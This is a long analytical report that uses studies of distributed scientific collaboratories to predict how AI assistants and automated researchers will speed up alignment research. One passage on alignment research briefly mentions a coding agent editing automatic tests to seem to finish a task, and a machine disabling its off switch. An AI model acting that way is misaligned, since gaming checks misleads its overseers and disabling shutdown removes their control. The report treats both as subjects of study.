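# What the history of distributed scientific collaboratories predicts about AI-accelerated alignment research

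## What is a collaboratory, and why compare it with AI research assistants?

A collaboratory is a "center without walls", a networked organisation that links distant scientists to each other, to instruments and to data. William Wulf coined the word from "collaboration" and "laboratory" in the late 1980s, while he was an assistant director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Over the following two decades, the NSF and other American agencies funded a series of collaboratories. Some succeeded and others were little used, and researchers spent years working out why.

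Companies that build advanced AI systems now hope to speed up research in a different way, by adding AI systems to research teams. One field they have in mind is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A distant oceanographer and an AI system have little in common, but each joins a team without having worked in person with its members. This similarity gives some reason to use the history of collaboratories to guess how AI-assisted research will go.

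### From one national laboratory to seven kinds of project

In a 1989 paper, Wulf defined a collaboratory as something that lets researchers anywhere in the country talk with colleagues, use instruments, share data and computing power, and consult digital libraries. *Collaboratories*, Finholt's review of projects up to 2000, groups the technology for this into three kinds. E-mail and online meetings link people to each other, the Web and digital libraries link them to information, and tools such as a viewer showing a remote instrument's current settings and status link them to facilities. Finholt thought that communication tools alone would probably not be enough, because joint research also needs specialised equipment and unique data sets.

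Colleagues can be effectively remote even when they work in the same building. Finholt cites older workplace studies in which the chance that two people talk to each other falls to almost nothing once they are more than thirty metres apart.

The idea was first discussed publicly at an NSF-sponsored workshop at Rockefeller University in New York on 17 and 18 March 1989, chaired by the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the information technologist Keith Uncapher. According to Finholt, they used their report to ask for computing infrastructure, trial collaboratories in several sciences, and studies of how scientists collaborated and used the trial systems. Without such studies, there would be little to draw on now except the builders' own hopes.

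Four years later, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, turned the idea into a costed programme in *National Collaboratories* (1993). Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, chaired the committee, which spent 1992 meeting molecular biologists, oceanographers and space physicists. Wulf had proposed a single collaboratory for the whole nation. The committee dropped that plan because the disciplines needed different things, according to the report's preface. It recommended many collaboratories that would share networks and software.

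The report also gave a more practical definition than Wulf's. A collaboratory was a distributed computer system with networked instruments, tools for joint work and digital libraries, plus the money and staff to maintain it and help people use it. The committee imagined up to 2,000 people at 5 to 20 institutions. The National Research Council recommended giving each trial project, or testbed, $6 million a year for five years, enough for about 50 full-time staff, including senior social scientists. The NSF's existing projects ran on about a tenth of that. One of them, the Worm Community System, served biologists who study a tiny nematode and had about four employees. The committee justified the larger sum by arguing that in communications systems, the working functions often take only 10 percent of the effort, and the rest goes into making the system available everywhere and keeping it running.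 That is an engineer's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it shows that the planners did not expect a clever prototype to change a science by itself.

By the early 2000s there were enough collaboratories to compare, and a group at the University of Michigan set up the Science of Collaboratories project, a five-year NSF-funded study. According to the project's own account, *The Science of Collaboratories*, general lessons were hard to extract because each collaboratory was an independent effort, shaped by its own mixture of social and technical circumstances. The group therefore collected cases. Hofer, Olson and Olson reported almost 200 in a 2006 set of slides, *Towards a Theory of Remote Scientific Collaboration (toTORSC)*. The collection later passed 717, by the count in the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015).

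Bos, Zimmerman and colleagues (2007), in *From Shared Databases to Communities of Practice*, sorted the cases into seven types. The descriptions here follow the short definitions that Ahmed, Poole and Trudeau, in *A Typology of Virtual Research Environments*, drew from that work:

- A *shared instrument* gives scientists remote use of an expensive device, such as a telescope.
- A *community data system* is a store of data that a scattered research community builds and maintains.
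- An *open community contribution system* combines the efforts of many separate individuals on one research problem, such as how proteins fold.
- A *virtual community of practice* is a network of people who discuss a shared research area online but run no joint projects.
- A *virtual learning community* helps people in an area share knowledge.
- A *distributed research center* pools talent, effort and resources around a topic and runs joint projects on it, much as a university centre does.
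- A *community infrastructure project* develops common resources for a field, such as software, standard protocols or new kinds of instrument.

A collaboratory can fit more than one of these types. Brown (2017), in *The Evolution of a Hybrid Collaboratory*, points out that the project classified each case by its dominant function and did not examine what happens when one organisation serves several. Her example, a laboratory for the study of human cognition at the University of California, San Diego, was both a community of practice and a distributed research centre, and she credits that mixture with helping it last for decades.

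Even so, the types are useful because people work together very differently in each. An astronomer who books time on a remote telescope hardly needs to know who used it the night before. Members of a distributed research centre have to agree on a question, divide the work and understand each other's half-finished results. Bos and colleagues found that bringing scientists into contact was relatively easy, but building larger organisations out of them was much harder. They attributed this to traditions of scientific independence, formal barriers between institutions, and the difficulty of sharing implicit knowledge. These problems should be greatest in distributed research centres, and an AI system that takes part in a research project is most like a member of one. An AI system that only searches a database for a scientist is more like an improved instrument.

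### Alignment research and the plan to automate it

Alignment research covers several kinds of work, and they would not all be equally easy to hand over.

Much alignment research consists of experiments on models. A researcher might train a language model to flatter its users, then test whether it has also become less truthful on questions unrelated to flattery. Evaluation measures how a finished system behaves. An evaluator might give a coding agent a task that it could appear to complete by editing the automatic tests, and count how often it does so. Interpretability studies the computations inside a model. A researcher might record a model's internal activity while it processes true and false sentences, then train a simple classifier on the recordings to test whether the model represents the difference. Theory works with mathematics instead of trained systems. A theorist might treat a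 machine and its owner as players in a game, give the owner an off switch, and prove under what conditions the machine gains nothing by disabling the switch.

In each of these examples, only part of the work has a definite answer. Anyone can count the edited tests again, but it takes judgement to decide whether the number is good evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere. A computer can check the proof about the off switch, but it can't check whether the assumptions describe any machine that a company will build.

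The best-known plan to automate this work dates from July 2023. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike described the strategy of a new OpenAI team that he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would train an automated alignment researcher of roughly human-level ability, then have it work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, and the team's target was mid-2027. The team was also recruiting engineers with little experience in alignment, so some of the human newcomers would lack the field's background too.

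The plan is attractive because people no longer have to solve the hardest problem themselves. Instead, they have to build a researcher that can solve it and judge whether its answer is good. If they cannot judge the answer, the plan has only shifted the difficulty from solving the problem to evaluating the solution.

OpenAI later set dates for a broader version of the goal, covering AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the second as a system that handles entire research projects on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first target and was making strong progress toward the second, which it now expected to reach in March 2028.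 It said the automated researcher should advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI systems) and alignment.

The first of the two targets, OpenAI's "research intern", is an AI research assistant, meaning that a human directs the project and the system does some of the tasks. These tasks are well defined, and some would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the later system would be able to set its own research questions, so the system, rather than a human, would choose what to do next. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments on its own. Anthropic, a rival developer, has since used that name for agents in its own experiments. Such an agent can still be supervised by humans, as OpenAI says its automated researcher would be.

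AI research assistants are already doing a great deal of work. Fortune reported that, as of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures effort rather than results. A laboratory could triple its experiments and still learn no faster if nobody had time to read the results, or if it was running the wrong experiments.

### The basis of the comparison

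Collaboratories and AI assistants are both meant to speed up research by adding contributors who don't share a local team's room, history or unwritten know-how.

Such a contributor misses the informal exchanges that happen inside a work group. In 1993, the National Research Council distinguished these from the way scientists share with outsiders. Inside the primary work group, scientists solve problems and interpret results largely through informal give and take, typically face to face, as when two or three people argue around a data plot or a blackboard. Trust, reciprocity and confidentiality govern these exchanges. Outside the group, scientists share mainly through talks and papers, which present a tidied version of the work.

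A remote colleague has a good deal of the second kind and little of the first. The National Research Council's 2015 report describes people in this position as both blind and invisible. They don't know what their colleagues are working on or where those colleagues are stuck, and their colleagues don't know how to help them. People who work in the same place notice such things without trying, but a scattered team has to spend time and effort reporting them. New members may also have trouble picking up habits that nobody has spelled out.

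An AI assistant is in a similar position. It has what it learned in training, including a vast amount of published science, and the code, documents and instructions that the team provides, but it missed the team's discussions at the blackboard. A team can narrow this gap by writing more down or recording its meetings, as good remote collaborations do, though somebody still has to notice what background the assistant needs.

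The resemblance is closer for an automated researcher than for an assistant. A human who sets an assistant's task and reads the result can supply much of the missing context, as a scientist does when sending samples to an outside laboratory with a page of instructions. A system that picks its own questions needs to have that context itself, including a sense of which results the team would find surprising and which it would dismiss as artefacts of the set-up.

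Applying collaboratory research to AI research assistants requires inference. The literatures on collaboratories and on automating alignment research rarely cite each other, and the collaboratory studies cover only human contributors. We can use their findings about what made remote contributions useful to make predictions about AI only if we assume that the causes behind those findings are also present when the contributor is a machine.

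A prediction in this report takes a condition that researchers found to govern success at a distance and applies it to AI contributors. The main source of these conditions is a theory from the Science of Collaboratories project, which its developers summarised in the newsletter of the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network. Two of the conditions are that participants can work somewhat independently and that the work is unambiguous. Applied to AI, these suggest that assistants will speed up an evaluation with a fixed procedure more than a project whose aim shifts with every result. If AI systems helped equally with both, the prediction would be wrong.

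Not every condition carries over to AI agents. Time zones caused real trouble for scattered teams because people need sleep and dislike late-night meetings, neither of which is true of an AI agent. Unwritten know-how is more likely to carry over, since neither a person nor an AI agent can use knowledge they have never received.

Two features of the evidence limit how reliable the predictions can be. The LTER summary of the theory says further research is needed to establish which factors matter most and in what circumstances. So the history can suggest where AI will help more and where less, but not by how much. The theory also counts outcomes besides the science itself as success, including scientists' careers, education, and funding and public perception. A collaboratory that trained many students but discovered little could do well by that measure. For alignment research the results are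 what count, so a condition that helped collaboratories succeed may be a poor guide to whether AI speeds up the research.

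## What did collaboratories achieve, and why were many little used?

Most of the collaboratories that researchers studied closely did something useful. One saved physicists a trip to Greenland, and another let scientists in three states look at the same tissue sample while a pathologist explained it. But several attracted far fewer scientists than their builders had hoped.

Low use does not always mean failure. Finholt compares a collaboratory to a specialised instrument, which can be worth having even if nobody needs it every day. Asking why scientists stayed away, and whether the research changed for those who took part, is more informative than measuring use.

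### The Worm Community System: liked, but not joined

In 1990, Bruce Schatz and others began building the Worm Community System for biologists who study *C. elegans*, a transparent worm. Some 1,400 researchers in more than 100 laboratories were trading worm data and frozen specimens. The system brought together drawings of the worm's anatomy, its genetic map, a directory of researchers, a database and an informal newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Links connected much of this material, which was a new idea when few scientists used the Web.

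*Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1994) describes biologists' attempts to join the system. Over three years, Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. They also worked with the developers, passing on bug reports and warnings about what the community would not tolerate, so they had no wish to find a failure. Most of the biologists liked the system, found it easy to use and thought it suited their work. But most had not signed on, and many used Gopher instead, a simple and much less capable program for finding documents on the internet.

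Biologists had trouble installing the software before they could reach the part that was easy to use. The full system ran on a Sun workstation under Unix, and most of the biologists worked on Macintoshes. To install it, they had to choose the right version of a graphics program, fetch files over the network, and persuade a campus computer centre to support an unfamiliar machine. One graduate student called the system a rocket and said that biologists needed a Model T. At one laboratory, two graduate students tried for three weeks and could not load it. Another laboratory had it on a computer belonging to plant geneticists upstairs, who let the worm biologists use it only on evenings and weekends.

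Money didn't reliably remove these obstacles. One of the poorest laboratories had outdated PCs but used the system actively, because its head had grown up tinkering with radios and enjoyed working out the connections. The richest had just won a large grant to connect all of biology on its campus, yet it faced a year's wait for network connections, and its members ended up laying the cables themselves. Star and Ruhleder argue that these obstacles interact. For example, a Sun workstation may be a sensible purchase on its own but a burden in a department where everyone who could help knows only Macintoshes.

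Even with better installation, competition would have remained a problem. Star and Ruhleder suggested adding a list of who was working on what, and were surprised that some biologists objected. Postdocs about to look for jobs and students who had not settled on a thesis topic did not want to tell rivals what they were working on, for fear of being "scooped", meaning that someone else would publish their result first. People were also nervous about attaching comments to shared data. One student said that being wrong in the newsletter carried no stigma, but that broadcasting a mistake through the system would be much more frightening.

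Contributing also took time. Two attempts to start an electronic bulletin board failed within two weeks because hardly anybody posted. As one postdoc explained, there were a hundred useful things to do, "but you don't get a Ph.D. for it". Low participation was especially damaging because the system's value depended on the material biologists put into it, so each person who didn't contribute made it a little less attractive to the next.

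### Remote instruments in Greenland and Washington State

The Upper Atmospheric Research Collaboratory (UARC) had a narrower purpose and a more promising group of users. Space physicists, who study phenomena such as the northern lights, used an observatory in Greenland, above the Arctic Circle. From the early 1990s, UARC sent them live readings from the observatory's instruments, mainly a large radar, so they could watch and discuss the data from their own offices. Space physicists were already used to collaborating, and the project team chose its first participants from people who already worked together. Finholt, one of the researchers who studied the project, uses the term "collaboration readiness" for how far participants want to work together and have reason to.

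At first the physicists worked much as before, gathering in small groups for planned periods of observation called campaigns, but they no longer had to fly to Greenland. More people joined in than had ever made the trip, though the newcomers mostly watched. Watching had some value, because beginners could see how experienced scientists worked and anyone could become more active when needed. Still, a count of people logged in would have overstated how many were contributing.

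The physicists wanted to follow events across the globe, so the team later added radars in Norway, Massachusetts, Puerto Rico and Peru, and then satellite data. Scientists who modeled the atmosphere could compare their simulations with the measurements and discuss any mismatch with the people who knew the instruments. In April 1997 more than fifty scientists from twenty laboratories logged in over four days to follow the effects of a coronal mass ejection, a huge eruption of material from the sun. Finholt thinks that seeing data from so many instruments at once encouraged the physicists to think more globally, but he treats the evidence as suggestive. Any such change is also hard to separate from their existing interest in global events, which was the reason for adding the instruments.

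While the science was expanding, UARC's users were struggling with its software. The first version needed NeXTStep, an operating system that few physicists had, so they had to get a separate workstation or modify one. The team rewrote the program in Java, which was supposed to let it run on any machine with a web browser. But Java was still changing quickly, and the new program worked only in trial versions of a few browsers on some operating systems. Users had to keep downloading new browsers, sometimes ones that nobody else at their institution used. According to Finholt, this extra effort severely undermined their confidence in UARC.

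Its successor, the Space Physics and Aeronomy Research Collaboratory (SPARC), ran from 1998 in an ordinary web browser and was available all the time, not just during campaigns. Physicists could check conditions and switch on an instrument when there was something worth measuring, rather than follow a fixed schedule. The team also shifted its emphasis from live data to the joint study of old recordings, which the scientists turned out to need more. The team had taken years to learn this, even though it included behavioural scientists and designed its system around the users.

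A collaboratory could also change the work of people who worked on site with the instruments. In 1993 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, began developing one for its Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), which studies pollution and waste at the molecular level. Scientists elsewhere could operate the laboratory's spectrometers and record results in a shared electronic notebook. In a 1998 study that Finholt summarises, Schur and colleagues interviewed scientists before they used the system and then observed it in use. The scientists complained that preparing experiments and reporting results took up time they wanted for analysis.

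The local scientists feared that they would become technicians, running machines for people elsewhere while their own work waited. Instead, the collaboratory saved so much effort that they had more time for their own projects. The remote users also spent less time on faxes and file transfers and more on interpreting data. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a new kind of contributor will free existing staff to do their own work, but it comes from observing only two teams, which worked on protein structure and detecting nuclear material.

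Local staff did not always welcome remote colleagues. Finholt describes fusion experiments in San Diego that scientists helped run from Livermore, several hundred miles away. The experiments worked, but some people in San Diego resented the outsiders, and the scientists in Livermore felt cut off because they couldn't see the warning lights or hear the alarms.

### Faster protocols at an AIDS research centre

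The largest speed-up in Finholt's review comes from the Great Lakes Regional Center for AIDS Research, which linked scientists at Northwestern and the universities of Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin from 1998. Its staff bought commercial programs for online lectures and screen sharing, wrote little software themselves, and trained a support person at each university. Scientists there reported that the tools cut the time to produce a clinical protocol, the plan for a study of patients, from weeks to hours.

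This comes from the scientists' memories rather than a timed comparison, but it is plausible. A document that four groups pass around by e-mail spends most of its time waiting in inboxes, and a joint session removes that wait. This saves time only in writing the protocol. The study still has to recruit and follow patients, which can take years.

*Comparative Case Study of Two Biomedical Research Collaboratories* (Schleyer, 2005) reports that a centre held seven virtual laboratory meetings in its first six months, but only five in a later 16-month period. It also broadcast nine seminars. As the large meetings became rarer, pairs of scientists who had never worked together began using the collaboratory's tools for joint projects. Someone counting only meetings would therefore have seen a decline while some of the intended collaborations were starting.

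The centre also used funding to overcome reluctance. Finholt writes that funding depended directly on scientists' willingness to collaborate, which the centre measured by whether they accepted and used the tools. He calls the approach coercive and says it worked because it brought in enough people to make the tools worth using. Schleyer describes a looser condition, in which funding depended on developing projects and new collaborations. On either account, the centre's scientists had a reason to learn unfamiliar software, while most of the worm biologists had none. The centre's scientists also had complementary skills, so they were not worried that a colleague there would scoop them. The director was one of the heaviest users.

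The centre nevertheless failed to win renewed funding and closed in September 2003. Seven of the eight new grants that a group of its founding investigators won in the first three years included people who had not been funded together before, and many members thought their research had benefited tremendously. But reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the centre, decided the new collaborations did not justify the cost. The reviewers may have been too strict, and Schleyer points out that nobody had agreed how much output such a centre should produce. But they were judging the research that came out of the collaborations, and faster protocol writing was at most a small part of that.

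Schleyer's second case, a centre for research on oral cancer, suggests that scientists will put up with an awkward tool if it lets them do something they want to do and can't do any other way. One project held online meetings to analyse survey data, and at first needed 15 to 20 minutes to get everyone connected. Its director didn't mind, because the group could not otherwise have looked at the data together. Members of another project kept using a shared workspace for patients' appointments and common files, but gave up its tool for organising meetings because it did not connect to their existing calendars.

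### NEESgrid and caBIG: large systems that outran their users

By 2000, funding agencies were ready to pay for much bigger systems. The NSF paid a team to build NEESgrid, a collaboratory for earthquake engineering, under a $10 million agreement that ran from 2001 to 2004 (Spencer, Butler and colleagues, *NEESgrid*, 2008). It was to link fifteen sites with equipment such as shaking tables and tsunami tanks, so that engineers anywhere could share data and take part in tests. More than sixty people worked on it, including software developers, earthquake engineers and social scientists.

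The developers and the engineers had trouble agreeing on what to build. In *Cyberenvironment Project Management* (Spencer, Butler and colleagues, 2006), members of the team admit that the sponsor, the engineers and the developers had no common set of goals. Most engineers had never seen such a system and could not say what they wanted from it. The developers preferred to build a rough version, collect reactions and revise it, which left parts of the design open for a long time. Many engineers wanted their equipment sites running soon and wanted precise answers early on about how the whole system would work.

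The team could have eased this conflict by giving the engineers something to try. Instead it spent about a year writing a detailed plan that it later dropped. The first substantial demonstration came more than halfway through the project. The team tested a building frame with one physical support in Illinois, another in Colorado and a third simulated by computer, and coordinated all three over the network. After that, the engineers understood much better what NEESgrid could and couldn't do for them. Spencer and colleagues also came to believe that an earthquake engineer should lead such a project, because other engineers would trust someone who shared their interests. They say that appointing a suitable director rescued NEESgrid after earlier leadership mistakes. They were judging their own project, so their admissions are more persuasive than their claim of eventual success.

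A more basic problem was that the system did not fit how the engineers worked. *Shake, Rattle and Roles* (Birnholtz and Horn, 2007) draws on interviews with 94 faculty members, students and technicians in earthquake engineering laboratories. They use machines powerful enough to destroy the structures they test, which can be as large as a full-size building and may take students months to construct. During a test, nearly everyone watches for signs that something is about to break at the wrong moment. Many thought they had to be in the room, and one engineer said, "I just cannot imagine not being there for the test". They usually analyze the data later, so taking part in a test remotely promised them little that they wanted. Birnholtz and Horn concluded that designers should stop trying to imitate physical presence and look for new roles that suit remote participants.

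The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, repeated several of these mistakes on a far larger scale. In 2004 it launched the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid, or caBIG, to let cancer researchers across the United States share data and software. The programme had cost at least $350 million by the end of 2010. An eight-member working group then interviewed 59 people at 46 institutions and published its findings as *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (National Cancer Institute, 2011). Supporters and critics made many of the same points, though the reviewers had expected them to be polarised. Everyone thought the original goals were right, and most agreed that the programme had grown into an overcomplicated software business.

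The tools for managing clinical trials are the clearest example. When caBIG staff visited 49 cancer centres in 2003 and early 2004, help with clinical data was among the needs mentioned most. The programme spent at least $50 million on such tools. By 2011, according to a chart it gave reviewers, only eight of the 51 centres using any caBIG software regularly used its clinical data tools. (Another of its tables put the number at fifteen.) Of the fifteen centres listed in 2004 as developers, adopters or advisers for the trial tools, only three were using them in 2011. Interviewees called the tools incomplete, too generic or too complex, and some parts had many bugs. Large centres had already spent millions on other systems and saw little reason to switch, while small ones lacked the programmers to make caBIG's software work with their existing systems.

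So asking scientists what they need and then building it is not enough to get it used. The worm biologists had helped design their system too. A new tool has to be better than whatever people are using by the time it arrives, and by enough to justify the effort of switching.

The exceptions in caBIG fit this explanation. Its most widely adopted tool for laboratory research, caTissue, tracked tissue samples. Commercial alternatives were scarce, several centres had no established system for the job, and the institute both required and subsidised the use of caBIG tools. The programme's shared vocabularies for describing data spread further, because companies could build them into the trial software that cancer centres had already bought. The reviewers thought that this work on standards was probably caBIG's greatest contribution. In The ASCO Post's *Lessons Learned from caBIG*, the medical informatics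 researcher Daniel Masys defends the programme more strongly, saying that "caBIG really works", and he too singles out the standards. He and the reviewers disagree mostly about whether the standards justified the cost of the rest of the programme.

### Why shared databases spread further

While collaboratories struggled to find users, some simpler services became part of everyday science. Finholt's main example is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. In 2000 it held 12,592 structures and received between 60,000 and 100,000 hits (requests to its server) a day. One visitor can produce many hits, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the fifty scientists who logged in to UARC, but the gap is still wide enough to need explaining.

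Finholt takes the contrast as a sign of how difficult it is to support complicated group work at a distance, and does not think the collaboratory idea had failed. That seems right, and the cases above suggest more specific reasons. A biologist who wants a protein structure can download it through a browser at any hour, without arranging a meeting or revealing a research plan. The file is useful even if no colleague ever visits the site, whereas a virtual laboratory meeting is useful only if other people attend.

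The archive does depend on cooperation, since somebody has to deposit the structures. But depositors hand over finished work, whereas the worm biologists worried about exposing work in progress. The Protein Data Bank would itself count as a collaboratory under the University of Michigan group's later classification, specifically a community data system. The collaboratories that spread most easily required little coordination among their users and left most of the research process unchanged.

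### What this predicts for AI tools

These histories suggest that an AI tool will spread quickly if a researcher can start using it alone, within the programs they already use, and benefit without waiting for colleagues to join. It will probably spread slowly if it needs a separate working environment or is useful only once many people contribute, unless a funder or employer pushes researchers to use it.

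Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, meet the conditions for quick adoption. An agent can work on a researcher's existing files in the same programming language, and the researcher can try it for an afternoon and stop using it if it doesn't help. Coding agents also suit experimental alignment research, which involves a great deal of programming. They are less useful to a theorist deciding which assumptions to make.

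The available evidence agrees with this, though it is a weak test. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents already account for more workdays than people do, which is far heavier use than the Worm Community System had. But that comparison covers all of the company's research, not just alignment. OpenAI also sells coding agents, so it has its own reasons to encourage their use, much as the AIDS centre had its own reasons to encourage use of its meeting software. Uptake among independent alignment researchers, who choose and pay for their own tools, would be a better test.

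If the pattern holds for AI tools too, low adoption will not hold them back as it did collaboratories. That would remove one obstacle to faster research, but it would not show that research had become faster. The AIDS centre got its scientists to use the tools, and they wrote protocols in hours, but its reviewers still wanted to know what the collaborations had produced. Similarly, a coding agent might build an alignment experiment in a morning without bringing the field any closer to knowing whether a model can be trusted.

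Low adoption could still hold back AI tools that depend on contributions from many people. If alignment researchers set up a shared record of failed experiments so that others would not repeat them, agents could write the entries. That would remove much of the labour that helped to end the worm biologists' bulletin boards. But researchers at competing companies might still refuse to let agents add their failed experiments, because rivals could learn from the list what they are trying to do.

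## Which research tasks could be done at a distance?

Some kinds of work went much better at a distance than others, even among scientists who used collaboratories. Space physicists could follow a radar in Greenland from their offices and discuss the readings, while many earthquake engineers could not imagine not being there for a test. In *Distance Matters*, Olson and Olson (2000) tried to explain why, using more than ten years of their own and their colleagues' research, including laboratory experiments and visits to companies and collaboratories. Their paper became a standard framework for studying remote work, although they offered its claims as hypotheses still to be tested.

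### What teams gained from sharing a room

Olson and Olson began with people who worked as close together as possible. At nine corporate sites, they observed teams that shared a project room, usually about the size of a conference room. One company measured the output of six such software teams in function points, which adjust for program complexity. The teams produced twice as many function points per unit of staff time as the company average and cut the time to market per function point by two thirds.

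People in these rooms could overhear that a colleague was stuck and go over to help. They could split into small groups and come back together without arranging a meeting. At another company, a team filled 42 flip charts in six weeks, and its members could refer to an idea by glancing at the right sheet. Most teams had feared too many interruptions from each other, but they came to prefer the arrangement.

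Besides sharing a room, the six teams had learned a new development method, had no other projects, and had reached a stage that seemed to call for intense effort. Olson and Olson therefore claim only that sharing a room at least helped. The company compared these teams with its own average, not with remote teams, so the doubling does not measure the effect of distance.

Their laboratory experiments come closer to measuring it. Groups of three people who already knew each other spent an hour and a half designing an automatic post office. Groups that worked remotely with a shared editor and an audio link produced worse designs than groups in the same room. Remote groups that also had good video did as well as those in the same room, but they spent more time clarifying what they meant and discussing how to organise the job. That extra effort may be harder to tolerate in a research project, which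 can last for years and whose members may not know at the start what they are trying to design.

### Four conditions for working apart

Olson and Olson concluded that remote work has a chance of succeeding when the participants have a lot of common ground, their work is loosely coupled, and they are ready both to collaborate and to use the technology.

Common ground is the knowledge that collaborators share and know they share. In one example, people in London waited 45 minutes for a one-hour video meeting with colleagues in Chicago. They could see that the room was empty but did not know why until somebody walked in soaked with melting snow. Anyone in Chicago would have known about the snowstorm. At a telecommunications company, by contrast, more than a thousand software engineers at four main sites worked successfully on millions of lines of shared code. They all knew who owned each part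 and who could change it, but newcomers needed about two years to learn what the long-standing members knew.

Coupling is how much a job depends on frequent interaction among the people doing it. Processing a travel claim is loosely coupled, because each person knows what to do when the form arrives. Designing something new is usually tightly coupled, because one person's idea changes what the others should do next. Olson and Olson repeatedly saw companies try to do tightly coupled work across sites and then give up. Two groups reorganized the work so that their sites needed to interact less. One, a software group, divided its design into modules and assigned each module to a single location. The other had been combining its financial figures by product line, which required staff in different countries to reconcile them, and switched to combining them by region.

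Coupling can also change during a project. Coauthors may plan an article together and then write separate sections alone. According to Olson and Olson, an ambiguous task stays tightly coupled until someone clears up the ambiguity. This should matter a great deal in research, where working out the question is often a large part of the job.

Collaboration readiness was high among the space physicists but lower among laboratory biologists. Olson and Olson spent several years encouraging biologists, including AIDS researchers, to share ideas and data. Many of the senior scientists were not interested because they feared being scooped, as some of the worm biologists did. Scientists were much keener if they needed another laboratory's skills, for example when only that laboratory could perform a certain analysis.

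Technology readiness means that people have the equipment, habits and support to use a new tool. At a large computer company, employees who were used to little more than basic file transfer received a shared online workspace without training. They said they were too busy to learn it, and one felt as if they had "missed a meeting where this was all explained". People put up with bad equipment for a long time. One man spent an hour every week leaning in to hear a quiet speakerphone and never asked for a better one.

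The two kinds of readiness mostly affect whether people collaborate at all. Common ground and coupling are more useful for predicting which tasks people can share, because both can vary a lot between tasks in the same project. Two colleagues may find it easy to divide up measurements but very hard to agree by e-mail on what to measure.

### The Theory of Remote Scientific Collaboration

The Science of Collaboratories project later expanded this framework into the Theory of Remote Scientific Collaboration, published as a book chapter in 2008. It groups the conditions for success into five clusters, which the LTER summary illustrates with examples:

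- *Nature of the work*: participants can work somewhat independently, and it is clear what they have to do.
- *Common ground*: they have collaborated successfully before, and they share a vocabulary or have a dictionary to translate between their terms.
- *Collaboration readiness*: the goals of the different groups are compatible, everybody gets something out of the project, and participants trust each other to do good work.
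- *Management, planning and decision making*: the leaders have enough time, each site has enough people and a contact person, and plans leave room for a change of direction.
- *Technology readiness*: the tools are reliable and useful, and technical help is available at every site.

The management cluster, the main addition, covers much of what went wrong in the earthquake engineers' NEESgrid project, where developers and engineers had no common set of goals.

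Developing new collaborations is also one of the theory's five kinds of success, so the Great Lakes AIDS centre could count as a partial success even though it lost its funding.

Olson (2010), in *Success Factors for Team Science*, describes the Collaboration Success Wizard, a questionnaire based on the theory. It gives a project's members a list of warning signs and suggestions for dealing with them. That seems a sensible use of the theory, but the theory lists so many conditions for success that it is hard to prove wrong, since almost any failed project will have lacked at least one of them.

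The theory's one bold claim is that revolutionary science happens when people with different points of view work on a common problem. Communication technology should help by bringing together more varied groups. According to the LTER summary, however, such groups also tend to have less common ground and less trust. It is hard to tell from case studies whether the benefits of variety outweigh these problems, so researchers turned to the publication record.

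### Do distant teams make fewer breakthroughs?

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents filed from 1976 to 2020. They called a team onsite if all its members were in the same city and remote otherwise. For almost 90,000 of the papers, from four journals, they also had statements of what each author did.

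They measured breakthroughs with a disruption score, based on how later papers cite a given paper. If later papers cite it without citing any of its references, it seems to have replaced the earlier work, and its score moves towards 1. If they cite it together with some of its references, it seems to have built on the earlier work, and its score moves towards −1. Later papers that cite some of its references but not the paper itself pull its score towards zero. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper presenting the human genome scores −0.017.

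A paper with a low disruption score can still be important, as the genome paper was, and it can also be original. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) covers 41 million papers and reports that those drawing on more novel sources of knowledge tend to be less disruptive.

Among papers by onsite teams, 28 percent had a disruption score above zero, compared with 22 percent of papers by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart on average. For patents, the share was 67 percent for onsite teams and 55 percent for the distant ones.

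Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. Remote teams tend to be larger, for example, and larger teams have lower scores. Lin and colleagues adjusted for team size, field, period, the authors' career length, their mix of disciplines and how many collaborators they shared, and also compared papers by the same authors. After all this, the predicted share of disruptive papers fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent with distance, and the share of disruptive patents from 58.2 to 56.5 percent. The difference for papers is very unlikely to be chance, since the study covers millions of them, but it amounts to roughly one paper in a hundred. Distant teams' papers also received more citations on average.

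The authors' contribution statements are more useful for predicting which tasks can be shared. Lin and colleagues found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams, and compared what the same people did in each:

| Activity | Share of scientists contributing, onsite | Share contributing, remote |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
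| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Team size again explains part of the fall in conceiving research at a distance. In teams of two, about 90 percent of members helped conceive the research, compared with about 40 percent in teams of ten. Adjusting for team size, field and period reduces the fall from 12 percentage points to about 5. Pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely were also less likely to conceive research together when they were apart, by about 5 points before adjustment and 2 points after.

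Lin and colleagues explain this by the kind of knowledge each task needs. Late, technical tasks rely more on codified knowledge, which people have made explicit and can send to each other, while early, conceptual tasks rely more on tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not written down, or cannot.

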